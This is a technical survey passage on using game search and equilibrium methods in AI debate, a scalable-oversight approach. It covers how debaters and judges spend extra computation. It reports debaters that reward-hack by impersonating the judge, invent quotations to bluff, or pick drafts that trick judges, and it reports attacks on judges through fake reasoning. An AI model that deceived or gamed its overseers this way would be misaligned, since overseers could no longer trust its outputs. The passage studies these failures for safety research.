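In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the searcher takes the draw. Each could gain 1 by changing strategy, so the gap is 1. After re-solving, the searcher takes the win and has nothing to gain by changing. But the opponent now loses 1 and could win 1 by ending the game. She would gain 2 by changing, so the gap doubles to 2.

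The searcher's exploitability is zero before and after the update, because a perfect opponent ends the game at once, whatever the searcher would have done next. The new strategy does no worse against this opponent and wins more from anyone who plays on by mistake, but it would fail the certificate at any tolerance below 1.

For someone who controls one player in a two-player zero-sum game, the relevant measure is therefore that player's exploitability. The best-response gap matters more to someone who needs the whole set of strategies to be stable, or who uses those strategies to predict what people will do. A developer training both sides of a debate needs this stability when the judge only sets the payoffs, because the argument for honesty depends on the assumption that neither debater would gain by changing strategy.

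With three or more players, a searcher who controls only one of them needs another measure besides the gap. A small gap means that no player can gain much by changing strategy alone, but it does not limit how much the searcher would lose if another player changed anyway. For example, an opponent might have two equally good actions, one of which greatly reduces the searcher's payoff. The searcher's worst-case payoff would reflect this risk, but it may be too pessimistic because it allows all the opponents to work together against the searcher.

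### Committing to a strategy first

Safe search is easier to define when the players have different roles. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses the best response to it. Researchers use this model to plan airport patrols and protect wildlife from poachers. The payoffs need not sum to zero, so the leader may want to encourage some of the follower's choices and discourage others.

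*Safe Search for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Ling and Brown, 2021) shows how ordinary search can fail here. In its example, chance picks branch A or branch B with equal probability, and the follower decides whether to leave or to stay and enter a subgame. The table gives the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| Branch | Follower leaves | Follower stays, blueprint | Follower stays, after search |
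|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| B | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Against the blueprint, the follower stays in A and leaves in B, so the leader averages 1.5. Search raises the leader's payoff by 1 in both subgames. But the follower knows that the leader will search, so he now leaves in A and stays in B, which lowers the leader's average to 0.5.

Ling and Brown's method keeps the follower's earlier choices the same by setting a minimum for his payoff in subgames the leader wants him to enter and a maximum in those it wants him to avoid. In the example, he must get at least 0 by staying in A and at most 2 by staying in B. A zero-sum gadget needs only maximums, because the searcher never benefits from leaving its opponent better off. When several subgames could follow one choice, the limits must also allow for the leader searching in all of them.

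If the follower best-responds to the leader's whole strategy, including its search, and breaks ties in the leader's favour, the method guarantees that the leader does at least as well as with the blueprint. The zero-sum theorem requires less, since it holds however the opponent plays.

Ling and Brown tested the method in Goofspiel with five cards per player, where tied bids waste the prize, so both players benefit from avoiding them. The blueprint earned the leader 5.03 points. Search, limited to 100 seconds per subgame, raised this to 5.29. A whole-game solver had found no improvement after 10,000 seconds, although it reached 5.65 after 18,000. With four cards, solving the whole game was better.

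The limits were also loosened in a version of Leduc hold'em where the house takes a cut. The leader lost 0.191 per hand with the blueprint and 0.186 with safe search. Allowing four times as much slack reduced the loss to 0.178, but eight times as much increased it to 0.212, worse than the blueprint.

### Following a mediator's recommendations

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody can gain by disobeying. This can give everyone a better result than choosing independently would. In the version for games with several moves, the mediator makes recommendations one decision at a time and stops advising a player who disobeys.

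A mediator's complete plan can be very large because it has to cover combinations of recommendations to both players. In *Safe Subgame Resolving for Extensive Form Correlated Equilibrium*, Ling and Fang (2022) note that even Battleship on a three-by-two grid can need a plan with more than 100 million numbers. Their mediator starts from a blueprint and recomputes its recommendations once play reaches a subgame.

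The new plan counts as safe if, for every recommendation, a player who disobeys gains either nothing or no more than under the blueprint. The mediator can therefore weaken a player's strong incentive to obey, as long as the player still gains nothing by disobeying. A fully safe plan also does not lower the players' combined payoff. The method guarantees safety by setting minimum values for obeying and maximum values for disobeying. It works only for two-player games without chance events, which excludes poker.

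In one test on Battleship, each player hid a one-square ship among six squares and had up to three shots. Players gained 1 point for sinking a ship and lost 2 if their own was sunk, so their combined payoff was highest if both ships survived. Under the blueprint strategy, they hid their ships and fired at random. Fully safe re-solving after the first exchange of shots raised their combined payoff from that point by about 0.17.

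Each sinking lowers the players' combined payoff by 1 point, so this result means that the probability of a ship being sunk after the first exchange fell from about 44% to 28%. The mediator tells the players where to hide their ships, so it can direct some shots towards empty squares, provided that neither player would do better by aiming elsewhere.

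## Whether debaters can use inference-time reasoning as game search

Debate is a two-player zero-sum game, which is the basic form the safety theorem for subgame solving requires. In principle, a debater could improve its next statement the way a Go or poker program improves its next move, by using extra computation to examine what might follow. A language model could do this by reasoning privately for longer, choosing among several drafts, or simulating the rest of the debate.

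### Debate as a game tree

Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate model in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice who can't judge a move that AlphaZero recommends can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends and the side with the higher score wins. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that any two-player zero-sum game can count as a debate about who wins it.

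*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original proposal mentions the zero-sum payoff only briefly and never defines the game formally. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do define it. In their version, each question *x* creates a separate game, and a strategy is any program that can produce a debater's statements. If the first debater's statements are *a*, the second's are *b*, and the judge V returns 1 when the first debater wins, the payoffs are

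u₁ = P[V(*x*, *a*, *b*) = 1] and u₂ = 1 − u₁

The judge is not a player here. The verdict sets the payoffs, just as the scoring rules do in Go.

| Part of a game | Equivalent in debate |
|---|---|
| Position | The question and the transcript so far |
| Move | A statement |
| Final payoff | The judge's verdict |
| Blueprint | The trained model, writing statements without extra reasoning |
| Leaf evaluation | A prediction of the verdict from an unfinished transcript |
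| Simulated opponent | Usually another copy of the same model |

Two of these parts are much harder to handle in debate. A Go player has at most 362 moves to choose from, but there are far too many possible statements to search them all, so a debater can search only among those that some model proposes. A Go program can also calculate the exact score at the end of the game, whereas a debater usually has to predict the verdict even for a finished transcript, and the judge may be wrong.

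During training, search could produce stronger debates to learn from, as it produces stronger games for AlphaZero. After training, Irving and colleagues expect the system to state its answer without a debate, but search could still help by privately simulating the debate to check the answer first.

### When debate resembles chess and when it resembles poker

Debate resembles chess if the debaters take turns and can see the whole transcript. If they write their statements at the same time, neither can see what the other is about to argue, so a good strategy may need to be random, as in poker.

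Suppose Alice's argument has two weak points, and she has room to defend only one of them properly. Bob will attack one. She wins 90% of the time if she has defended the point he attacks and 50% if she has not. She can instead cover both points briefly, which gives her a 65% chance of winning whichever one he attacks.

If Bob speaks first, Alice defends the point he attacked and wins 90% of the time. If Alice speaks first, Bob will attack whatever she left undefended, so she should cover both points, which wins 65% of the time. If they write simultaneously, she should defend one point chosen at random, which wins 70% of the time whatever Bob does. Alice's best statement therefore depends on the order of play, even though the facts and the judge are the same.

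Speaking second helps in practice too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports a significant bias towards the second debater when debaters take turns. In an experiment with handwritten digits by Irving and colleagues, the honest player won 90.4% of six-pixel games when moving second and 87.4% when moving first. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements as one remedy, but note that the resulting game may be noisier or harder to learn.

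Private knowledge can also make debate more like poker. A debater that has noticed a flaw in its own argument may know something its opponent does not. If it answers every objection except the one it cannot meet, its silence reveals the weakness, much as a poker player who bets only with good cards reveals a weak hand by not betting. In many experiments the debaters have read a text that the judge has not, but this does not create hidden information between the debaters, because both have read it.

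With unlimited computation, both debaters would find the flaw in an argument. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that limited computation makes debate somewhat like a game with hidden information. To address this, they propose letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make a deliberate lie easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute.

### What a debater can compute before making a statement

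The simplest method is to let the model reason privately for longer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave each debater a scratchpad that its opponent could not see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did the same. A model may use the scratchpad to anticipate objections, but nothing requires it to, and any variation in its arguments comes from ordinary sampling randomness.

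Best-of-N sampling is more systematic. Khan and colleagues had a debater write N versions of its argument. A second model, which had not read the source text, predicted how likely a judge was to side with each version, and the debater submitted the highest-scoring one.

The debaters wrote simultaneously, so the real reply did not yet exist. In its place, Khan and colleagues used a fixed sentence in which the opponent merely insisted that its own answer was best. In one of their examples, the predicted chances of winning against this sentence were about 99.98% for one draft and 95% for another. Both drafts look almost certain to win, and the prediction is little help in judging how either would fare against a real objection.

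In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the text writes several criticisms of the debater's argument, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater uses it to revise the argument. The debater therefore considers objections, but the critic is instructed to help the debater, not to find the opponent's most damaging reply. A closer equivalent of game search would generate the opponent's likely replies to each draft and choose the draft that does best against the strongest of them.

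Tree search continues this for several turns. The players in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment searched with AlphaZero's PUCT rule and chose the most-visited move each time. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) describes Monte Carlo tree search over a conversation. A language model proposes several responses, and the program plays the conversation forward many times with a simulated user. It then gives the response with the highest average value. For debate, the program would have to simulate an opponent who is trying to win.

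A debater can also prepare part of the tree in advance. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) builds a "rehearsal tree" of supporting arguments and likely counterarguments for each main claim. During the debate, the program looks up the prepared claims most similar to the one it is considering. This is closer to consulting a blueprint than to solving the current position, because the tree covers only objections the model generated beforehand.

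### Computing an equilibrium over statements

All the methods so far end by choosing one statement. An equilibrium solver instead gives each candidate a probability, so it could handle cases like Alice's choice between two weak points.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied such a solver to question answering. One player, the generator, privately learns whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer, then picks an answer from a list. The other player, the discriminator, sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both score 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The same language model supplies both players' initial strategies.

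This game has many equilibria, and some of them are false. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the players can score perfectly by treating "Nairobi" as the correct answer and "Honolulu" as the incorrect one, as long as they agree. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from its initial strategy. After many rounds, the generator's probability for an answer *y* approaches a value proportional to

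π₁(*y*) · exp(Q(*y*)/λ)

where π₁ is its initial strategy, Q(*y*) is the average payoff from giving that answer and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers start at 60% and 40%, with average payoffs of 0.25 and 0.35. With λ at 0.1, the value that Jacob and colleagues used, their probabilities become 36% and 64%.

The method needs no further training, and on several benchmarks a model with 7 billion parameters using it outperformed models with 65 billion and 540 billion. But the two players share a payoff, so neither looks for flaws in the other's answer. The method makes a model's answers consistent with the model's own assessments of them, and their accuracy depends on the initial strategies favouring correct answers.

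In *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) gave the players opposing aims. They turned dialogue into an extensive-form game by treating an instruction to the language model as a player's move and the text the model writes in response as a chance event. In their debates, players chose a style of argument for each move, appealing to logic, to the speaker's character or to emotion. Another language model scored the result, and CFR computed the probability of choosing each style at each point in the debate.

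Over 200 generated debates, a player using the model without guidance could gain an average of 0.106, on a scale from 0 to 1, by switching to the CFR strategy. When both players used the CFR strategy, a player could gain only 0.024 by deviating from it. These figures directly measure how close play came to equilibrium, which is rare in research on debate, but they cover only deviations to other styles on the list. Poker programs lost far more to opponents who could bet outside the programs' abstraction, and a debater restricted to three styles may have a similar problem. Gemp and colleagues also describe a version that proposes new instructions, tests them against the current equilibrium and adds the best to the list.

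Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, asked whether a program could reach equilibrium without listing the possible statements at all. They assume access to an oracle that returns the best statement against everything the opponent has argued so far. An exact oracle is not enough, because in general the regret can still grow with the square root of N, the number of possible statements. If the oracle adds random noise to each statement's total before choosing, the regret after T debates is at most proportional to

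√(T ln N)

For statements of 500 bits, √N is about 10⁷⁵, while ln N is about 347. As with CFR, low regret on both sides brings the debaters' average play close to an equilibrium. The noise is necessary because it makes the player's choices hard to predict. The result requires an oracle that finds the best reply among all possible statements, and a language model that writes a good reply does not meet this requirement.

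The table compares the methods by the two features that matter most for equilibrium play.

| Method | Does it consider an adversary's reply? | Does it choose probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer private reasoning | Only if the model happens to | No |
| Best-of-N with a fixed reply | No | No |
| Critique-and-refinement | It considers a helper's objections | No |
| Tree search with a simulated opponent | Yes, for several turns | Usually not |
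| The Consensus Game | No, the players cooperate | Yes |
| CFR over argument styles | Yes, within the list of styles | Yes |
| Regret minimisation with a noisy oracle | Yes, through the opponent's past play | Yes, through the noise |

### Experiments with more computation

Khan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of best-of-N in debate. Their questions, from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY, were about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens. Only the debaters could read the story. They argued simultaneously in each of three rounds, and a tool marked quotations that appeared in the story. When each argument was the best of 16 GPT-4-Turbo drafts, language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without debate.

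The researchers created 20 debaters from four language models, with different numbers of drafts and critiques. They rated the debaters' persuasiveness in a tournament, then had each one debate a copy of itself. The more persuasive the debater, the more often the judge reached the right answer. Persuasiveness depended most on the choice of language model, so this trend is not purely an effect of inference-time computation. But the trend also held among just the best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1.

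GPT-4-Turbo's persuasiveness rose with the number of drafts up to 16, then levelled off. The 32-draft version also sampled more randomly, so the extra drafts may not be why it levelled off. Critique-and-refinement helped less than best-of-N, and combining the two helped less than best-of-N alone with the same number of model calls. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful criticism is harder than recognising a good argument.

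These gains have not carried over well to other settings. Kenton and colleagues based their prompts on Khan and colleagues' and tested nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, using about 5 million model calls. Neither best-of-N sampling nor extra turns had much effect on judge accuracy. Khan and colleagues had also tried debates where the judge had the same information as the debaters, and a GPT-4 judge usually did worse with a debate than when it answered directly.

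Chen and colleagues tested their idea about noise on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. After each round, the debaters saw the judge's probability for each answer. The researchers added random errors to these probabilities, made the debaters' text more random, or did both. Doing both raised the share of correct verdicts (one-tailed *p* = 0.045), and the judge declined to answer less often. The evidence is weak, because the result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three versions. The researchers also never ran the regret-minimising algorithm, so the experiment shows at most that some randomness helps.

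Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary the models, the judge or the format, rather than how much each debater computes before a statement. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different strength. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge as debaters. The researchers expected this, since both debaters in a match improve together. If both debaters searched more, the benefits might cancel out in the same way.

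*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to varying computation. Its baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. Debate uses more computation, so the researchers also tried two independent consultants on a set of programming problems. Adding the second consultant did not close the gap with debate for either of the two model pairings tested. A second debater has a reason to check the first one's answer, whereas the second consultant only added more advocacy, so the way a system uses extra computation seems to matter more than the amount.

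*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models on feedback from an AI judge and varied the number of statements the judge saw. Alice either spoke alone, faced a reply from Bob, or faced a reply and then gave a rebuttal. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra statement kept the verdicts accurate for longer and improved the trained model's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the weak judge's results nearly matched the standard judge's results without a rebuttal. The debaters actually made these extra statements, whereas a debater that only imagines the reply and rebuttal has to generate both itself, and the judge never sees them.

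### Whether the honest side gains more

More persuasive debaters make debate safer only if the honest side gains more than the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues measured this by giving each debater two Elo ratings, one for arguing correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall.

In consultancy, by contrast, choosing among more drafts helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong answer, and judges became less accurate. Because the same optimisation method favoured honesty only when an opponent could reply, this is the best evidence so far that the adversarial structure of debate matters.

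Part of the honest side's advantage may have another explanation. Companies train these models to be honest, and the models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a false answer. Critique-and-refinement made concessions more common, because a critic could raise objections that the dishonest debater could not answer. Khan and colleagues changed their prompts to reduce concessions, and they warn that concessions inflate the judge's accuracy. They also say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A model that lies readily might gain more from search than these models did.

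*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that, on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, arguments against the model's beliefs received higher quality ratings, especially for clarity and relevance. A debater that selects drafts by how good they look on their own may therefore favour the side that does worse in a debate.

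Two other results suggest that debate mainly limits the dishonest side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate made judges 7.3 to 10 percentage points less likely to endorse a wrong answer in three model pairings, and hardly changed how often they rejected right answers. In a variant that Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater chooses which answer to defend. Compared with judges who heard from a consultant given the same choice, judges in open debate were slightly less accurate when the debater chose the right answer and much more accurate when it chose the wrong one.

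The rules also affect how much a liar can gain from search. In the digit experiment, the honest player's 88.9% win rate depended on requiring the liar to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could win if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest player won only 74.4% of six-pixel games, because the liar could change its story in different branches of the tree. Requiring a commitment at the start removes many of the branches open to a dishonest debater.

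### How far the analogy holds

The main argument for the analogy is that a debater can test a statement before making it. Suppose Alice speaks first and has two drafts, one that defends one of her two weak points in detail and one that covers both briefly. A predicted judge who sees only her draft might give the detailed one a 95% chance of winning and the brief one 85%. When she simulates Bob's best attack on each, the chances fall to 50% and 65%, so she switches to the brief draft. Writing more drafts without simulating Bob's reply would not have corrected her mistake.

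Debaters also have room to improve in this way. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually with poorly chosen quotations.

Search can find a refutation only if the model proposes it. If a model writes the decisive reply once in 10,000 drafts, a set of 16 drafts will include it about 0.16% of the time. KataGo had the same problem with moves to which its network gave a low probability, but its search rule, PUCT, gives every legal move some chance of being searched. Debate has no list of legal statements that would allow this.

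The limit on proposals also helps by keeping the debater fairly close to its trained strategy, since best-of-N can make any particular statement at most N times as likely as it was before. Ataraxos, the Stratego program, needed an explicit penalty to stay close to its trained strategy, and search made it weaker when the penalty was removed. A tree search that optimises a debater's wording over many steps against a predicted judge has no such limit unless its designers add one.

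The main argument against the analogy is that most of these methods compute a best response to a fixed prediction, not an equilibrium strategy. Trying to win the real judge's verdict is part of the game, but best-of-N selects drafts using predictions of both the judge and the opponent. Khan and colleagues got the largest gains when the model that selected the drafts was the same as the judge, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to that judge, although accuracy also rose with different judges.

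In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate helped some judges more than others. Debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among language-model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A debater that searches for arguments by predicting one judge's verdicts could therefore choose poor arguments for another judge.

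A debater who relies on a fixed prediction of the opponent can be exploited even if the judge model is perfect. Suppose Alice and Bob write simultaneously, and her simulations show Bob attacking the first weak point 60% of the time. Defending that point gives her a predicted 74% chance of winning, so she always defends it. If Bob knows this, he attacks the second point instead, and her chance falls to 50%. Choosing at random which point to defend would have guaranteed her 70%. Unsafe subgame solving fails in the same way, and a more accurate simulation of Bob's usual play would not prevent it.

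This objection is weaker when debaters take turns and have no private knowledge. The opponent sees each statement before replying, so the debater gains nothing by randomising, and a search that judges each statement by the strongest reply to it approximates minimax. The search's accuracy depends on how accurate the predicted verdicts are and whether the model can propose the strongest replies.

Even an exact search would exploit weaknesses in the rules. If the last statement gets no answer, search will favour saving a misleading claim for the end. Irving and colleagues point out that a player who is behind has an incentive to take risks when only winning counts. Suppose one draft will leave the judge 40% convinced, which is certain to lose. Another has a 30% chance of leaving the judge 60% convinced and a 70% chance of leaving the judge 10% convinced. A debater maximising its chance of winning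 picks the second draft, although it leaves the judge less convinced on average. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding debaters according to a graded score, so that such gambles lower their expected reward.

For simultaneous debates, a program could combine the drafts with an equilibrium solver. With 16 drafts for each side, it would need 256 predicted verdicts to fill a payoff table, which would be easy to solve. The solution would give how often the debater should use each draft. It would protect against all 16 of the opponent's drafts instead of only the most likely one, but the opponent could still win with a draft that isn't in the table.

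## Whether more reasoning by the judge makes debate harder to exploit

A judge can also use extra computation by reasoning for longer before giving a verdict. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that AlphaZero could learn from self-play because the winner is easy to verify. In debate, the judge's verdict is the payoff, so longer reasoning by the judge changes the game itself, unlike a debater's search, which changes only that debater's strategy within the game.

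### How a better judge changes the payoffs

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose, at the same time, whether to argue honestly or to mislead. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. When only one of them misleads, a hasty judge sides with the misleading debater 60% of the time. A careful judge, who reasons for longer, sides with the honest one 70% of the time. The table gives Alice's chance of winning.

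| Alice's choice | Hasty judge, Bob honest | Hasty judge, Bob misleads | Careful judge, Bob honest | Careful judge, Bob misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Mislead | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

Under the hasty judge, Alice and Bob each do better by misleading, whatever the other does, so both mislead at equilibrium. Under the careful judge, both are honest at equilibrium. Each wins half the time in either case, so the win rate does not show whether the debaters are honest or misleading.

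A debater who always misleads has an exploitability of zero under the hasty judge and 20 percentage points under the careful one. A debater who is always honest has an exploitability of 10 points under the hasty judge and zero under the careful one. The theorem behind safe subgame solving compares two strategies in a game with fixed payoffs, so it does not cover a change of judge, which changes the payoffs.

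A somewhat better judge may also leave the debaters' equilibrium strategies unchanged. If longer reasoning cut the misleading debater's win rate only from 60% to 52%, both debaters would still mislead.

### Judges as players and judges who commit

If the judge is scored on correct verdicts, it becomes a player, and reasoning for longer is a way to play better without changing the payoffs. Engels and colleagues model oversight this way, with separate Elo ratings for judges and debaters. They estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the overseen system is 400 Elo points stronger in general ability than its overseer, compared with 9% to 14% for the three other oversight games in their study. However, scoring a judge requires known answers, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. If the debaters also compete with each other, the game has three players,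 and the two-player safety theorem no longer applies.

Prover-estimator debate gives part of the judge's work to a player. One debater, the prover, breaks its argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each step is to be correct. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the aim is to reduce the risk from persuasive arguments that are hard for a judge to evaluate. Because the estimator's payoff depends on its estimates, its extra reasoning counts as search by a player rather than reasoning by the judge.

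A judge can also commit to a verdict rule before the debate, such as reasoning for 10,000 tokens eight separate times and taking the majority verdict. This procedure is then part of the game's rules, so the debaters can search against fixed payoffs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the judge as a rule that meets two conditions. When the correct answer is "yes", the honest debater must win with a probability above one half, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. When it is "no", the debater arguing "yes" must win with a probability below one half, whatever it does. Choosing the rule is a leader-follower problem, so a designer has to test each rule against debaters who have adapted to it.

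### How much reasoning improves verdicts

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. The models had to pick the better of two responses and saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of correct choices; guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
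|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, no reasoning | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| 0.6 billion, with reasoning | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| 4 billion, no reasoning | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 4 billion, with reasoning | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |
| 4 billion, no reasoning, with a written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 |

Reasoning helped the larger model most on hard chat and reasoning tasks, adding about 19 points to each. It took 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation, depending on the category. Combining several verdicts that this model gave without reasoning took three times the computation and added less than two points in any category. On safety questions, a detailed rubric worked better than reasoning. The smallest model still did worse than guessing on hard chat and safety.

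Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern on three benchmarks with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge can check each step. It helped little on safety and factual knowledge, where it sometimes made verdicts worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that handle both images and text, reports that reasoning helped larger models little and may have amplified their biases.

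These tests have no debaters, whereas a judge in a debate must also decide how far to trust the debaters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate improved the verdicts for three pairs of models but made no difference for two others. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked claims much less often after a critic had spoken. Extra reasoning would probably help such a judge most if the judge used it to check those claims. It could also make the critic less useful, because a judge who reasons well has less to learn from a critic.

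### Remaining biases and deliberate attacks

Reasoning usually makes judges more consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse response with extra words, their 4-billion-parameter judge was 83% consistent when it reasoned first and 74% consistent when it didn't. Across all the biases they tested, consistency averaged about 91% with reasoning and 85% without.

Large biases remain, however. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, falsely told AI judges that most people preferred the wrong answer. On one set of human preferences, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% accuracy to 37%. Its counterpart without explicit reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, fell from 70% to 25%, while GPT-4o, which also lacks explicit reasoning, fell only from 76% to 65%. Across two pairs of related models and four preference sets, the reasoning model lost less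 accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, even though the researchers conclude that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to this bias. GPT-4o's result suggests that other differences between models can matter more than reasoning.

Text that only looks like reasoning can also mislead a judge. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, tested 17 models by inserting phrases such as "let me think" between a correct answer and a wrong one. Models without explicit reasoning kept their original verdicts about 10% more often than reasoning models did. On preference questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell from 79% to 65%. When the inserted text was a longer fabricated argument, reasoning models held up better on factual questions and worse on preference questions. Prompts that warned against such cues or asked for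 reflection improved accuracy by up to 10% on factual questions but did little for preference questions, where asking reasoning models to reflect sometimes lowered their accuracy by 8%.

A real chain of reasoning can be just as misleading. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (How Long Reasoning Chains, 2026) showed judges the reasoning behind answers to factual questions, only 23% of which were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the share of answers that a Qwen3-8B judge accepted from 58% to 88% and lowered its accuracy from 58% to 33%. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 74%. Giving a judge more to read is therefore different from letting it reason for longer, and a weak judge may judge more accurately without seeing a debater's full reasoning.

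Research on other kinds of attack is more encouraging. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned for longer, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero in many cases, with some important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found similar benefits in smaller open models when their reasoning was hidden, but more reasoning made the models less robust if attackers could see it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust. These experiments did not test debate judges, but they give a reason to hide a judge's reasoning from the debaters.

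Debaters may also influence how much the judge reasons. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, when Alice trained without an opponent, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her answers contained them. When she trained against Bob under the standard judge, she did not develop this behaviour, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

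The researchers then switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its written response to under 50 words. Bob learned to invent quotations and accuse Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. So the judge's reasoning did protect against bluffing in that experiment, although the researchers weakened the judge in two ways at once.

### Choosing the best of many statements

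Best-of-N sampling lets a debater exploit an imperfect judge without any training, because the highest score may reflect the judge's error as well as the draft's quality.

Random error alone does not make quality fall. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 drafts will score about 2.5 above average, and half of that gain will come from higher quality. Quality falls when bad drafts are especially common among those with the very highest scores.

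Suppose 60% of a debater's drafts are correct and score 0.70, 39% are plainly wrong and score 0.40, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95 because they contain a trick. The debater submits a draft with a trick whenever it has one, and otherwise submits a correct draft if it can.

| Number of drafts | Average score of the chosen draft | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 94% |
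| 16 | 0.74 | 85% |
| 64 | 0.82 | 53% |
| 256 | 0.93 | 8% |

With few drafts, selection mostly removes plainly wrong ones. With more, it mostly finds drafts that trick the judge, but the score keeps rising, so the debater can't see the change from the score. If a more careful judge fell for only a tenth of the tricks, the chosen draft would still be correct 77% of the time with 256 drafts. It would then take about ten times as many drafts to reduce accuracy by the same amount, so better judging would delay the problem but not remove it.

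Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested selection on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then scored the debates without reasoning. The researchers could work out the effect of any amount of selection from this one pool. If a solution ranks *r*-th from the bottom among 50, the probability that it is the best of *n* random draws is

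(*r*/50)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/50)ⁿ

The top solution's probability therefore rises from 2% with one draw to 33% with 20.

On the programming problems, choosing among more solutions raised the predicted win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. On the visual puzzles, choosing among more solutions raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the formal proofs, the rebuttal raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critique made no measurable difference on average, but the main experiment used only 28 questions, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

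Letting the judge reason about the programming problems raised accuracy noticeably only when there was no critic. Critiques from the stronger model helped more than extra reasoning by the weaker judge.

One of their examples shows that a critique can win despite containing an error. A program used an incorrect formula for the average length of a random walk, which gave 6 steps in a simple case. A weak critique also gave 6 and left the judge 59% confident that the program was correct. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The true answer is 5, so the judge reached the right verdict based on a faulty calculation.

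### Training against a judge that reasons

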